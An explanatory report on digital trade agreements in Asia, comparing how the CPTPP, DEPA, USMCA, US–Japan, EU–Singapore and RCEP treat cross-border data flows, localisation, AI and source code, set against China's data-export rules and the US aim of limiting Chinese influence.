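# Digital trade rules on data and AI as a means of limiting Chinese influence in Asia

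## What digital trade rules are and how China became their target

A digital trade agreement is a treaty, or a chapter of one, that sets rules for trade carried out or delivered electronically, including the movement of data between countries. *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade* (Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei, 2024) cites a count of 167 trade agreements with digital trade provisions by the end of 2022, 109 of which had a separate chapter on the subject. The rules began as a commercial matter, but since the mid-2010s the United States and several of its partners have also treated them as a way to compete with China, on the theory that setting the rules for how data moves around Asia will keep China from doing so.

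### A shop in Jakarta

A cross-border data flow is the electronic transfer of information, personal or not, from one country to another. For example, a shop in Jakarta might keep its stock list, sales records and customers' addresses in software that it rents from a foreign company and that runs in a data centre in Singapore. When a customer in Kuala Lumpur types in her address, it goes to Singapore, and the shop's owner reads it in Jakarta. Cloud companies, which rent out storage and computing power over the internet, save money by putting many customers on shared machines. They would lose much of that saving if they built a data centre in every country.

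Statisticians would count both of this shop's sales as digital trade. The *Handbook on Measuring Digital Trade*, written by the World Trade Organization and three other international bodies, counts a sale between countries if it is "digitally ordered and/or digitally delivered". The shirt counts because the customer ordered it online, even though it travels by plane. The software rental counts because it is delivered over a computer network, as only services can be. The shirt would not count if the customer had ordered it by telephone or ordinary typed email. The statistics also leave out data that nobody pays for, such as the searches people send to a search engine. Treaty rules on data generally do cover such transfers when a business makes them, so the rules apply to more activity than the trade figures measure.

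The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) put world exports of digitally delivered services at $5.26 trillion in 2025, or 15.2% of all exports of goods and services. Asia's exports of these services grew by 12% that year, compared with 9% for Europe and North America.

AI makes access to data and computers abroad more valuable. Developers train models on large collections of text, images and records, and pooling records from ten countries requires all ten governments to allow the transfer. Training also takes specialised chips, which sit in relatively few data centres, so firms elsewhere rent time on them remotely. Most firms will never own a model, so they will use other companies' models. If the Jakarta shop uses a chatbot to answer its customers, each question may go to a server abroad, which makes the exchange both a data flow and an imported service. The WTO reports that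 trade in computer services rose 11% in 2025, to $1.22 trillion, and gives firms' adoption of AI as one reason.

A government can interrupt all this through data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country. If Indonesia imposed one on the shop's customer details, the shop would need a provider with an Indonesian data centre, perhaps at a higher price, and its present provider would have to build one or lose the customer. Governments defend such laws as a way to protect privacy and national security or to give the police access to evidence. The laws can also steer business to local firms. *Governing Data in the Asia-Pacific* (Goodman and Risberg, 2021), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, relays the usual objections that companies have to build storage they do not need and that every extra site gives intruders another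 place to get in.

### What a treaty commitment is worth

Under the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule, a member that gives one trading partner an advantage must give it to every other member. One of the rule's listed exceptions lets countries sign trade agreements among themselves and keep the benefits inside the group, if they meet certain conditions. Without that exception, Japan could not offer the United States better terms than it offers China. WTO economists estimate that the share of world trade on most-favoured-nation terms, judged by the tariffs that apply, fell from 80% at the start of 2025 to 72% by the end of February 2026. The rest takes place under exceptions or outright departures from the rule.

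The strength of a commitment in a trade agreement depends heavily on its verb. If a government "shall allow" data to leave the country, the commitment is binding, and a partner can bring a case over a breach if the treaty provides for dispute settlement. A best-endeavour commitment, worded as "shall endeavour to allow", only requires the government to try, and a partner will struggle to prove that it didn't. Jones and colleagues add that a commitment can also be soft because its wording is so vague that each government can do more or less as it likes, or because the treaty gives no outside body the power to interpret and enforce it.

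This is why the label "non-binding" can mislead. Goodman and Risberg apply it to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, but DEPA is a treaty. Jones and colleagues, who coded 12 agreements provision by provision, describe DEPA and the other Singapore-led agreements more exactly. They find that these agreements keep core elements of the earlier American ones and add 14 further issues, including digital identities and AI governance, though many of the additions are soft.

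In 2021, China applied to join DEPA and the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a much broader trade pact of Pacific countries. A country that joins a treaty after others have negotiated it generally accepts the existing text, and the current members decide whether to admit it. CPTPP members can veto new entrants. At a January 2022 hearing, David Feith, a former State Department official, urged them to veto China's application (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Strategic Importance of Digital Economic Engagement in the Indo-Pacific*, 2022).

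### American, European and Chinese approaches to data

The United States had no general federal privacy law when Goodman and Risberg surveyed the field in 2021, only rules for particular sectors, state laws and company practice. Abroad, it pushed for data to move freely and opposed measures that its large technology companies saw as obstacles to their business. According to Jones and colleagues, more than half of the new digital provisions in trade agreements between 2000 and 2019 appeared in agreements the United States had signed. The United States has pushed less hard since 2021, when the president's special negotiating authority from Congress expired and the Biden administration turned away from trade agreements. It has also begun to restrict transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China.

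The European Union treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and its General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, holds any business that handles Europeans' data to a high standard. For years this made the EU wary of promising free data flows in trade deals. Its 2018 agreement with Japan, as Goodman and Risberg note, contained only a commitment to revisit the question within three years. The EU has since become more willing. Its December 2020 agreement with Britain has substantial digital provisions, and a protocol adding rules on data flows to the Japanese agreement took effect in 2024.

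Goodman and Risberg write that China treats data as "a strategic asset of the state". Its law sets high privacy standards for companies and individuals but leaves the government wide surveillance powers. But in November 2020 China signed the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an Asian trade agreement, and accepted binding rules on data flows and localisation in principle for the first time, though with very broad exceptions. In March 2024 its internet regulator exempted many routine business data transfers from security review.

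### The claim that America should write the rules

American digital trade rules are older than the rivalry with China. The US free trade agreement with Singapore, in force since 2004, already contained some. China entered the public argument with the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which the United States negotiated with 11 other Pacific countries. When the talks ended on 5 October 2015, President Barack Obama said in a White House statement (2015) that "we can't let countries like China write the rules of the global economy", and he tied writing the rules to opening markets for American products. His defence secretary, Ashton Carter, had said that year that passing the TPP was "as important to me as another aircraft carrier". The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements for the government, reprinted the remark in *National Security and Foreign Policy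 Authorities on President Obama's Trade Agenda*. In a May 2016 *Washington Post* article, Obama wrote of the rules of world trade that "the United States, not countries like China, should write them".

These claims were about the whole pact, which covered tariffs, labour and environmental standards, and many other subjects besides data. Not every supporter of the TPP in Asia liked the argument. The day after Obama's article, the Asian Trade Centre's *Who Writes the Rules for Trade?* called three of his arguments "deeply problematic". The writer, who said they were about as enthusiastic about the TPP as anyone, valued it for the reforms it would prompt within member countries.

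President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the TPP in early 2017. The other 11 members went ahead with the CPTPP and kept the digital commitments that American negotiators had worked for. By 2021 rejoining was politically toxic in Washington, and advocates of American rule-writing argued instead for an agreement on digital trade alone. Brookings' *Digital trade deal ripe for the Indo-Pacific*, an opinion article from that spring, warned that RCEP's digital rules "largely reflect China's approach to digital trade" and that standards could fall further without American leadership.

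That reading of RCEP is open to doubt, because fourteen other governments signed the same exceptions and some had their own reasons to want flexibility. Vietnam, for example, had already won a five-year exemption from the ban on data localisation in the CPTPP, which was negotiated without China.

The White House was interested all the same. *US out to counter China in Asia with proposed digital trade deal*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post, described officials discussing a digital pact as the administration "seeks ways to check China's influence in the region". Possible members included Japan, Australia, Singapore and Malaysia. Shastry (2021), in *Digital Trade in the Indo-Pacific*, described the purpose more bluntly as a coalition that would set "digital rules of the road which would exclude China". Xi Jinping had criticized such ideas at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders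 that July, saying that "[e]xclusion, confrontation and division could only lead to a dead end."

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wrote in *U.S. Options to Engage on Digital Trade and Economic Issues* (2022) that the United States could be "a rule maker or a rule taker" in the region. *DEPA and the Path Back to TPP*, published by WITA, a Washington trade association, named Europe alongside China among those filling the gap with rules often at odds with American interests.

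The idea of a digital pact contributed to the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), a US-led initiative launched in May 2022. According to the Wilson Center's *The Indo-Pacific Region Needs a Comprehensive Digital Trade Agenda*, IPEF's 14 countries made up 40% of the world economy.

### Markets, rules and exclusion

People who talk about limiting Chinese influence through trade rules can mean quite different things. At the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing in January 2022, all three witnesses favoured a digital agreement, but each relied on a different reason.

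Christine Bliss, who represented American services companies, talked mostly about markets. She put US digital services exports to the Asia-Pacific at $124 billion and expected them to grow a great deal if governments in the region stopped requiring companies to store data domestically. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, was more concerned with whose rules the region would adopt, and wanted "an affirmative alternative to the Chinese approach". Steve Chabot, the subcommittee's senior Republican, also feared that Americans would have to "play by rules that were written in Beijing". Feith called for "digital trade expansion with friends and digital trade limitation with rivals". He wanted an agreement too, but considered it insufficient without controls on data going to China.

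Bliss and Cutler also wanted to counter China, so the three positions overlapped. They would differ, however, if China signed the rules and kept them. An exporter should welcome this because a very large market would open. Someone who wants American rules to prevail should welcome it too, because Beijing would be bound by a text it did not write. For anyone who aims to keep Chinese firms out, it would be a defeat, because the treaty would protect those firms in every member country. Feith replied that China would not keep the rules and wanted to join the CPTPP chiefly to weaken them. If so, keeping China out also protects the rules, but if he is wrong, it gives up the greater benefit of having China follow them.

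The aims also call for different treaties. Cutler recommended flexible terms that would "cast a wide net" in Southeast Asia, where Chinese technology companies were expanding. Bliss wanted a binding, enforceable agreement with like-minded partners, naming Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. More governments would join an agreement on Cutler's terms, but each would have to do less.

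To keep Chinese firms out, a government needs a separate restriction aimed at China or its companies, either in its own law or in a treaty. A clause that lets data leave Indonesia does not stop a shop in Jakarta from renting its software from Alibaba instead of Amazon.

### The agreements by date

Asian governments have continued to make digital rules without the United States. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed its first standalone, legally binding digital agreement in November 2026 (Cepeda, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, 2026). In October 2025, ASEAN and China had signed an upgraded trade agreement with a new chapter on the digital economy (Zhang, Ma and Zhang, *China-ASEAN FTA 3.0 takes effect on Dec 1*, 2026). It took effect just over two weeks after ASEAN signed its own digital agreement (Xinhua, *What benefits will China-ASEAN FTA 3.0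 bring to ASEAN and beyond*, 2026). Goodman and Risberg supply most of the signing dates for 2018 to 2020.

- February 2016: Twelve countries, including the United States, sign the TPP.
- 8 March 2018: The 11 countries left after the US withdrawal sign the CPTPP.
- 30 November 2018: The United States, Mexico and Canada sign the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA).
- 7 October 2019: The United States and Japan sign a Digital Trade Agreement.
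- June 2020: Chile, New Zealand and Singapore sign DEPA, which South Korea joins in 2024.
- 6 August 2020: Singapore and Australia sign a Digital Economy Agreement.
- 15 November 2020: China and 14 other Asia-Pacific countries sign RCEP.
- May 2022: The United States and 13 partners launch IPEF.
- July 2024: A group of WTO members publishes the text of an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, without US support.
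- October 2025: The United States signs its first reciprocal trade agreements, bilateral deals negotiated under tariff pressure, with Malaysia and Cambodia.
- 28 October 2025: China and ASEAN sign the upgrade of their trade agreement, in force since 1 December 2026.
- 14 November 2026: ASEAN's members sign the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), due to enter into force 180 days later.

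## What free-flow clauses require and what their exceptions allow

A free-flow clause is a treaty article that obliges governments to let businesses transfer data abroad, subject to exceptions. The wording of these clauses is similar across agreements because negotiators copied much of it from the TPP. The exceptions vary more. Some agreements let a tribunal decide whether a government had good reason to block a transfer, while others leave that decision to the government.

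The CPTPP kept the TPP's text on the free flow of data, and DEPA then repeated it. China has applied to join both the CPTPP and DEPA.

### What the CPTPP obliges governments to do

Article 14.11 says each member "shall allow" information, including personal information, to cross its borders electronically when the transfer is for the business of a "covered person". According to *Electronic Commerce*, a bilingual edition of the chapter on the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal, covered persons include investors and service suppliers from member countries and their investments in other members, but not banks or other financial institutions.

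Under article 14.13, on localisation, a government may not make a covered person use or place servers in its territory as a condition for doing business there. It can apply where article 14.11 does not. If Vietnam required an Australian payroll company to keep a copy of its records on a Vietnamese server but let it send another copy to Sydney, only article 14.13 would apply, because the data could still leave. If Vietnam banned sending the records abroad, article 14.11 would apply, and usually article 14.13 would too, because the company would have to process the records on a machine inside Vietnam.

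Neither article applies to government procurement or to information held by or for a government, so a government can keep its tax database at home without giving a reason. Members could also exempt particular laws when they made their commitments on services and investment, and the data articles do not apply to the exempted parts. Malaysia and Vietnam had two years' protection from litigation over existing measures, and Vietnam had a five-year exemption from the localisation ban. All of these periods have ended.

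Two features of article 14.11 could limit its use against China. It does not require data to stay within member countries, so an Australian company could argue that Vietnam must let it send records to Shanghai. It also protects companies largely according to where they are established, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore can qualify as a Singaporean service supplier. However, other members may refuse the treaty's benefits to a foreign-owned shell company that does no substantial business in Singapore.

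### The tests a restriction has to pass

A government that breaches either article can still rely on the public policy exception, which permits data restrictions that serve aims such as privacy and meet specified tests. In the CPTPP, these tests are nearly identical for both articles.

The restriction must pursue a "legitimate public policy objective". The treaty does not define or list such objectives, so privacy, public health, consumer protection and police access to evidence could all qualify, and few governments would fail this requirement.

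The government must also avoid applying the restriction in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade". This test concerns how a law works in practice. For example, a government would struggle to justify citing privacy to stop Canadian cloud companies from exporting medical records if it let a domestic rival export the same kind of records to the same kind of data centre.

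Finally, the restriction must be no greater than "required to achieve the objective". Most disputes would probably be about this condition. The complaining government would propose a milder measure, such as encryption, contractual duties on the foreign recipient or a right for regulators to inspect the records, and argue that it would protect people just as well.

WTO tribunals have long read the similar word "necessary" this way, weighing the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade, then asking whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that China could not justify letting only certain state-owned companies import books and films, because the government could have reviewed the content itself. A CPTPP panel might read "required" the same way or a little more loosely. No panel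 appears to have applied these tests to a data law, so any prediction of how one would rule is partly a guess.

Chapter 29 of the CPTPP, published by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) as *Exceptions and General Provisions*, also borrows three general exceptions from the WTO's agreement on services, the GATS. They allow measures necessary to protect public morals or public order, to protect life or health, or to enforce laws consistent with the treaty, including privacy laws. A government whose measure fails the tests in article 14.11 can still try to justify it under these exceptions.

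Chapter 29 also contains a security exception, which lets a government depart from its obligations by taking any measure it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security. This wording makes the exception self-judging, meaning that the government invoking it decides whether its conditions are met. The WTO's security exception has similar wording, but it also lists the circumstances in which it applies, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether such an emergency existed. The CPTPP has no such list. A panel might still examine whether a government had invoked the exception in good faith, but it would have little else to review.

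The CPTPP has a strict exception for ordinary policy and a very loose one for security, so a government can avoid the strict tests by calling its measure a security matter. The main restraint is political, because a government that calls payroll records essential to its security encourages its partners to say the same about theirs.

### Six agreements compared

The United States kept tightening the wording after it left the TPP. Under the USMCA's digital chapter, published as the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), a government may not "prohibit or restrict" data transfers. Brookings considers this an improvement on the CPTPP's "shall allow", which it reads as treating restriction as the default and free movement as something governments grant.

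Other changes probably matter more. A restriction must be "necessary" to achieve its objective, which is the term used in the WTO test. Under a footnote, a measure fails if it treats transfers differently solely because they cross a border and thereby puts another member's service suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. The ban on localisation has no public policy exception. A government that wants to require local servers has to rely on the security exception or on the three exceptions borrowed from the GATS, which the agreement applies to its digital chapter, according to *How Canada Surrendered Policy Flexibility for Data Localization Rules in the USMCA* (2018). The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, kept by the trade compliance association ICPA, still listed the chapter's obligations as fully binding in October 2026.

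The *Agreement between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2019) repeats most of this and has a separate rule for finance. Neither country may require a financial company to keep its servers in the country as long as regulators have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing" access to the data abroad. This access requirement is a milder alternative to localisation. The agreement is the strictest American text in Asia, but it binds only one Asian country. Its 22 articles include no procedure for settling disputes, so no tribunal can enforce them, and either country can leave on four months' notice.

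DEPA, by contrast, has become more enforceable. In the *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* (Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry, 2020), the parties "affirm their level of commitments" on data transfers and localisation and then quote the CPTPP's articles, but an annex kept both articles out of dispute settlement. The *Protocol to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2023) changed this on 19 March 2024. Its stated purpose is to strengthen the legal certainty and enforceability of key rules. As Kim explains in *Why South Korea and Japan Need a Digital Trade Agreement*, the protocol removed the annex's exemptions, so DEPA's members can now bring disputes over data transfers and localisation.

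The European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* with Singapore (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) forbids five kinds of restriction rather than restrictions in general. These include requirements to store data locally and bans on storing it in the other party's territory. Requiring companies to get approval before a transfer does not clearly fall under any of the five, although refusing approval might. A footnote lists aims that count as legitimate, including health, cybersecurity and "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence".

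The EU text has a separate, much wider exception for personal data. Each side may keep whatever privacy measures it "deems appropriate", including rules on transfers, as long as its law offers ways to send data abroad under generally applicable conditions. The EU, which many American advocates of free data flows treat as an ally on this subject, has therefore kept much of the decision for itself. But it has less discretion than RCEP gives its members, because a tribunal could check whether a lawful way to transfer the data exists.

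| Agreement | Duty on transfers | Local server requirements | Public policy exception | Who judges necessity | Can governments litigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Must allow | Banned, with the same exception | Legitimate aim, no unfair discrimination, no more than required | A panel | Yes |
| DEPA | Must allow | Banned, with the same exception | Same as CPTPP | A tribunal | Yes, since March 2024 |
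| USMCA | Must not prohibit or restrict | Banned, with no public policy exception | Must be necessary; border-based rules that hurt foreign suppliers fail | A panel | Yes |
| US–Japan | Must not prohibit or restrict | Banned, with no public policy exception; separate rule for finance | Same as USMCA | No tribunal | No |
| EU–Singapore | Must not impose five listed restrictions | On the banned list | Legitimate aim, no unfair discrimination, no more than necessary; wide privacy exception | A panel, but each party for privacy measures | Yes |
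| RCEP | Must not prevent | Banned, with the same exception | No unfair discrimination; no limit on severity | The restricting government | No |

All six agreements also have a security exception, and all six leave out data that governments hold.

### Why China could sign RCEP

RCEP's obligations closely resemble the CPTPP's. Chapter 12, published as DFAT's *Electronic Commerce*, bars governments from preventing transfers that a covered person makes for business and from demanding local servers. But the public policy exception protects any measure that the restricting government "considers necessary", and a footnote confirms that "the implementing Party" decides what is necessary. RCEP also omits the CPTPP's condition that a restriction be no greater than required.

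The chapter also has its own security exception, which ends with the sentence "Such measures shall not be disputed by other Parties." If governments disagree about anything else in the chapter, they can consult each other and then go to the RCEP Joint Committee, where every member has a seat, but they cannot go to a tribunal. Members must reconsider this exclusion in a general review due from 2027, but litigation would apply only between members that agree to it.

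These terms meant that China could sign RCEP without changing its laws. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, already required some companies to store data in China, and in November 2020 its legislature was considering two more draft data laws, which it passed in 2021. Under the CPTPP, another government could have asked a panel whether those laws went further than necessary, whereas RCEP lets China decide that for itself.

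Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam got even more flexibility, with a five-year delay before the data articles applied to them. The first three can ask for another three years. Vietnam's delay ends at the start of 2027.

Kim describes RCEP's commitments as ones "a country can largely ignore at will". This is close to the truth but slightly overstated, because the ban on arbitrary discrimination is not self-judging. If China let Korean companies export customer records but stopped Japanese companies from exporting the same kind, Japan could say that China had broken the treaty, though it could not get a ruling.

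### China's rules on sending data abroad

China's current system is based on the Cybersecurity Law and two 2021 laws, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs most of it.

China's system has a storage rule and a transfer rule. The storage rule requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to keep personal information and important data in China. These operators are organisations in fields such as energy, finance, transport and telecommunications whose systems would cause serious national harm if they failed. "Important data" means data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety. The Personal Information Protection Law extends the storage rule to other companies that handle more personal information than a threshold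 set by the regulator.

The transfer rule classifies data exports by volume and sensitivity. Sensitive personal information includes medical records, financial accounts, biometric data and any data about children under 14. The thresholds below have applied since March 2024, with volumes counted from 1 January each year.

| What leaves China | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Important data, in any amount | Pass a security assessment |
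| Personal information from an operator of critical information infrastructure | Pass a security assessment, unless exempt |
| Ordinary personal information on 1 million people or more, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | Pass a security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | Sign a standard contract or obtain certification |
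| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None of these |

In a security assessment, the regulator examines why the company wants to send the data, how much it would send, how well the recipient would protect it and what laws apply at the destination. The regulator can refuse, and an approval lasts three years. A company that uses the standard contract signs the regulator's template with the foreign recipient and files it with the provincial office, along with its own risk assessment, but does not have to wait for permission. Certification by an accredited body is available for the same middle band and suits groups that regularly move data between their own offices. Detailed rules for certification took effect on 1 January 2026.

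The 2024 provisions also exempted many transfers whatever their size. A company can send personal information abroad when a contract with the person requires it, such as a hotel booking, a delivery or a payment. It can send employees' records abroad to manage its staff, and anyone's records in an emergency that threatens life or property. Foreign data sent to China for processing can leave again. None of these exemptions covers important data, but companies may assume that data is not important unless the authorities have told them or announced that it is. Free-trade zones can go further by listing the data they restrict and allowing the rest to leave.

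### Would China's rules pass the CPTPP's tests?

A defender of China's system would first point out that most transfers need no approval. The CPTPP requires members to "allow" transfers, and it recognises that each may have its own regulatory requirements. Britain, a CPTPP member since December 2024, has a privacy law that makes many companies sign standard contracts before they send personal data abroad. For a company, China's middle band looks much the same. The 2024 exemptions also support this defence, because they show a government fitting its restrictions to the risk, as the "no greater than required" test requires.

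The defender would add that the regulator usually approves applications. In April 2025 it reported that it had assessed 44 applications involving important data and rejected seven. The defender could also point to Vietnam, which has been a CPTPP member since 2019 and issued a decree in 2022 that requires domestic companies to store certain data in the country. No other member is known to have brought a case over it. If these arguments failed, China could call the remaining restrictions a matter of essential security, which the CPTPP lets each member judge for itself.

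The opposing argument focuses on the storage rule, Article 14.13, which is meant to stop governments from requiring local servers. China requires them of whole categories of companies, whether or not those companies ask to send data abroad. China would have to show that it could not protect the data in a less restrictive way. The finance rule in the US–Japan agreement suggests that it could, by letting companies store data abroad as long as its regulators have full access. China might answer that it is worried about a foreign government seizing the data or cutting off access. That answer is reasonable for a power grid's control systems, but weaker for a retailer that crosses a threshold because it has many customers.

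Critics would also attack the category of important data, because "social stability" and "the economy" could cover almost anything and officials can add to the category later. A company that is refused can request a review, but the same regulator conducts it and the result is final. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether a decision protected privacy or a Chinese competitor. A rejection rate of about one in six does not settle this question either, since it excludes companies that never applied because they expected a refusal or could not wait.

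The standard contract, certification and the exemptions would probably survive a challenge under the CPTPP. The storage rule and the assessment of important data look much harder to defend under the public policy exception, and China would probably have to use the security exception for at least part of them. American negotiators wanted that security exception in the TPP for their own use, and it could let China keep much of its present system without clearly breaking the treaty. This is awkward for both sides of the debate in Washington about whether China would follow the rules it signed.

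### Hospital scans under each treaty

Suppose a private hospital group in Malaysia has agreed to send two million patient scans to a company in Australia that wants to train a diagnostic model on them. The Malaysian government orders the group to keep the scans in the country. If the hospitals were public, none of the six agreements would help the Australian company, because all of them exclude information that governments hold. The agreements only limit what the government can do when a hospital is willing to share its scans, and do not require any hospital to share them.

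Under the CPTPP, the order restricts a data transfer for an Australian service supplier's business, so it breaches article 14.11 unless an exception applies or Malaysia has reserved the right to make such rules. Article 14.13 is less certain to apply, because the order binds a Malaysian company and trade agreements mainly protect foreign companies.

Patient privacy is a legitimate objective. Australia would ask whether Malaysian companies may train models on the same scans, and whether Malaysia lets hospitals send them abroad for other purposes, such as a second opinion. It would then propose a milder restriction. For example, the group could remove names and dates, or the Australian company could train its model on a secure computer in Malaysia and take only the finished model home.

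Malaysia could reply that removing names is not enough. A team at the Mayo Clinic showed in 2019 that face-recognition software could match head scans to photographs of the people scanned. This finding supports holding back head scans much more strongly than X-rays of knees. An order that covered every scan, with no way to apply for an exemption, would be at real risk of failing. Training on a secure local computer might not satisfy Australia either, because the scans would still stay in Malaysia.

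If the hospital group were in South Korea and the company in New Zealand, DEPA would apply, and the legal argument would be almost the same. New Zealand could take the case to a tribunal, which the 2020 text did not allow.

The government would have a weaker defense under the USMCA. If Mexico let hospitals share scans with Mexican companies but stopped them from sharing with an American one solely because the scans would cross the border, the footnote would probably defeat Mexico's use of the public policy exception. Mexico could still invoke the GATS exceptions for health and privacy, but it would have to prove that the order was necessary. If an American investor owned the hospital group, the ban on local server requirements would clearly apply too, and Mexico could rely only on those exceptions and the one for security.

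If Japan issued the same order against an American company, the order would raise the same questions, but no tribunal could decide them. The United States could complain, threaten to retaliate in some other area or give notice to end the agreement.

Under the EU–Singapore agreement, Singapore's freedom to restrict the transfer depends largely on whether the scans still identify patients. If they do, Singapore can apply the privacy rules it thinks appropriate when a German company requests the scans, but its law must provide some general way to send personal data abroad. The privacy exception would not protect an order that blocked every way of doing so. If the hospitals had truly anonymised the scans, the exception would no longer apply, and Singapore would have to show that the order went no further than necessary for its health or AI safety aims.

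RCEP would apply if the hospital group were in Shanghai and the company in Japan. Chinese law treats medical records as sensitive, so sending identifiable scans of 10,000 or more patients abroad in a year would require a security assessment. Two million scans would almost certainly come from at least that many patients. If the regulator refused the transfer, Japan could ask for consultations and raise the matter in the RCEP Joint Committee. But China would decide whether the refusal was necessary, and Japan has agreed in RCEP not to dispute a refusal that China describes as a matter of essential security.

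## What trade agreements say about AI, algorithms and source code

A company that has trained a diagnostic model on hospital scans will want to sell it abroad, where governments may want to know how it works before doctors rely on it. Some trade agreements have an article on AI, in which governments mostly promise to cooperate. Others don't mention AI but stop governments from demanding a program's source code, and these limits are usually binding. Li and Tanita's *AI-Related Disciplines* similarly separates rules specifically about AI from rules in related fields such as data.

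### Articles that name AI

DEPA's article 8.2 is the model for many of the other AI clauses. Law Insider's *Common use of Artificial Intelligence Clause in Contracts* reproduces its wording. Members "recognise" that the use of AI is spreading and "acknowledge" the benefits of a shared approach. They "shall endeavour" to promote ethical and governance frameworks for AI, taking account of principles such as transparency and fairness.

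A government would find it quite hard to breach this article. Singapore had published a voluntary AI framework in 2019, a year before it signed the agreement. China could accept the article without changing any law, and in 2019 it joined the other G20 governments in endorsing AI principles with much the same content.

The 2020 agreement between Singapore and Australia goes a little further. The two governments "shall cooperate" on AI, including by sharing research and industry practices. This is a duty, but they only have to cooperate in line with their own policies, and a few meetings a year would probably be enough. On frameworks for governing AI, the agreement again says "shall endeavour". Its terms on trade documents are much firmer. Under article 12 of DFAT's *Australia Singapore Digital Economy Agreement*, each government "shall accept" electronic versions of its trade documents as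 equivalent to paper, with two exceptions. Singapore could point to a breach if Australian customs rejected a valid electronic form, but could hardly do so because a year of AI cooperation had been disappointing.

Britain and Singapore made weaker commitments. The general cooperation article in the UK government's *UK Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023) commits them to "endeavour to cooperate", and the AI article uses similar language.

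The EU–Singapore agreement has no article on AI and mentions it mainly as a reason for departing from the treaty's rules. Article 14 lists AI as a subject for the Digital Partnership, a separate cooperation arrangement. The mention with the most legal effect is in the footnote on legitimate aims for restricting data transfers. Under the text published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the same aims can justify demands for source code.

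Jones and colleagues link the difference in wording to what each government wanted. American negotiators wanted market access for technology companies, which required firm obligations. Singapore wanted regulators to work together and digital systems to be compatible, and it was drafting rules for subjects that few governments had regulated. Its soft articles may have influence if regulators copy one another's frameworks, but no government can usefully enforce them.

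DEFA, the ASEAN pact, also has common rules on AI, according to Cepeda, though members will move at different speeds. She lists digital payments, digital identities and electronic trade documents as early projects. ASEAN (2026) announced the end of negotiations on 30 May, but a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), found no published text the day after the signing in November. Philippine labour groups criticised the lack of transparency, according to the Daily Tribune's *DEFA* page. Without the text, the public could not yet check whether the AI article creates any duties. When ASEAN set the scope of the talks in 2023, it put AI under cooperation on "emerging topics", so soft wording seems likely.

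### How many agreements cover AI

AI provisions are still rare in trade agreements. Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) reported that 2.5% of trade agreements worldwide mentioned AI explicitly. It counted 14 in the Asia-Pacific, nine with provisions specifically on AI and five that mentioned it as part of broader cooperation. If the 2.5% includes those 14, the total must be about 550 agreements or more, well above the 375 in force. The percentage therefore depends a lot on which agreements one counts.

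*Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) uses two databases of trade agreements, DESTA and the more specialised TAPED, which covers digital provisions, to identify 16 agreements with AI-related rules, covering 50 countries. It scores each agreement on five subjects: privacy, data flows, the location of computers, open government data and domestic data infrastructure. The scores reflect both how prominent a provision is and how strongly it binds.

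One study found that the subjects trade agreements cover were converging faster than how binding their rules are. Rules on data flows and localisation were often obligations, while those on open data and infrastructure were weak. The study's five subjects do not include source code, though rules on it may affect AI regulation more directly than rules on any of the five. Counting agreements whose main text mentions AI would also miss the US–Malaysia agreement, which restricts what Malaysia can demand from an American AI company.

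### From source code to "proprietary knowledge"

Source code is a program's instructions in the form that programmers write and read. Companies usually keep it secret because copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas behind it. Some governments have demanded source code as a condition of entering their markets, and exporters fear that officials will pass it to local competitors.

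Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, copied from the TPP, bars a member from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software that a person from another member country owns. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. Governments can still order changes to code to make it comply with their laws. However, *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025) points out that the article does not expressly let regulators see the code, so an official might have to order a correction without being able to look for the fault.

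The USMCA broadened the ban by dropping the limit to mass-market software and extending protection to any "algorithm expressed in that source code". The Korea–Singapore agreement, in the text published by KITA (2022), defines an algorithm in nearly the same words as the USMCA, as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. The USMCA also added an exception that lets a regulator or court obtain code or algorithms for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as it guards against leaks. The US–Japan agreement has the same rule.

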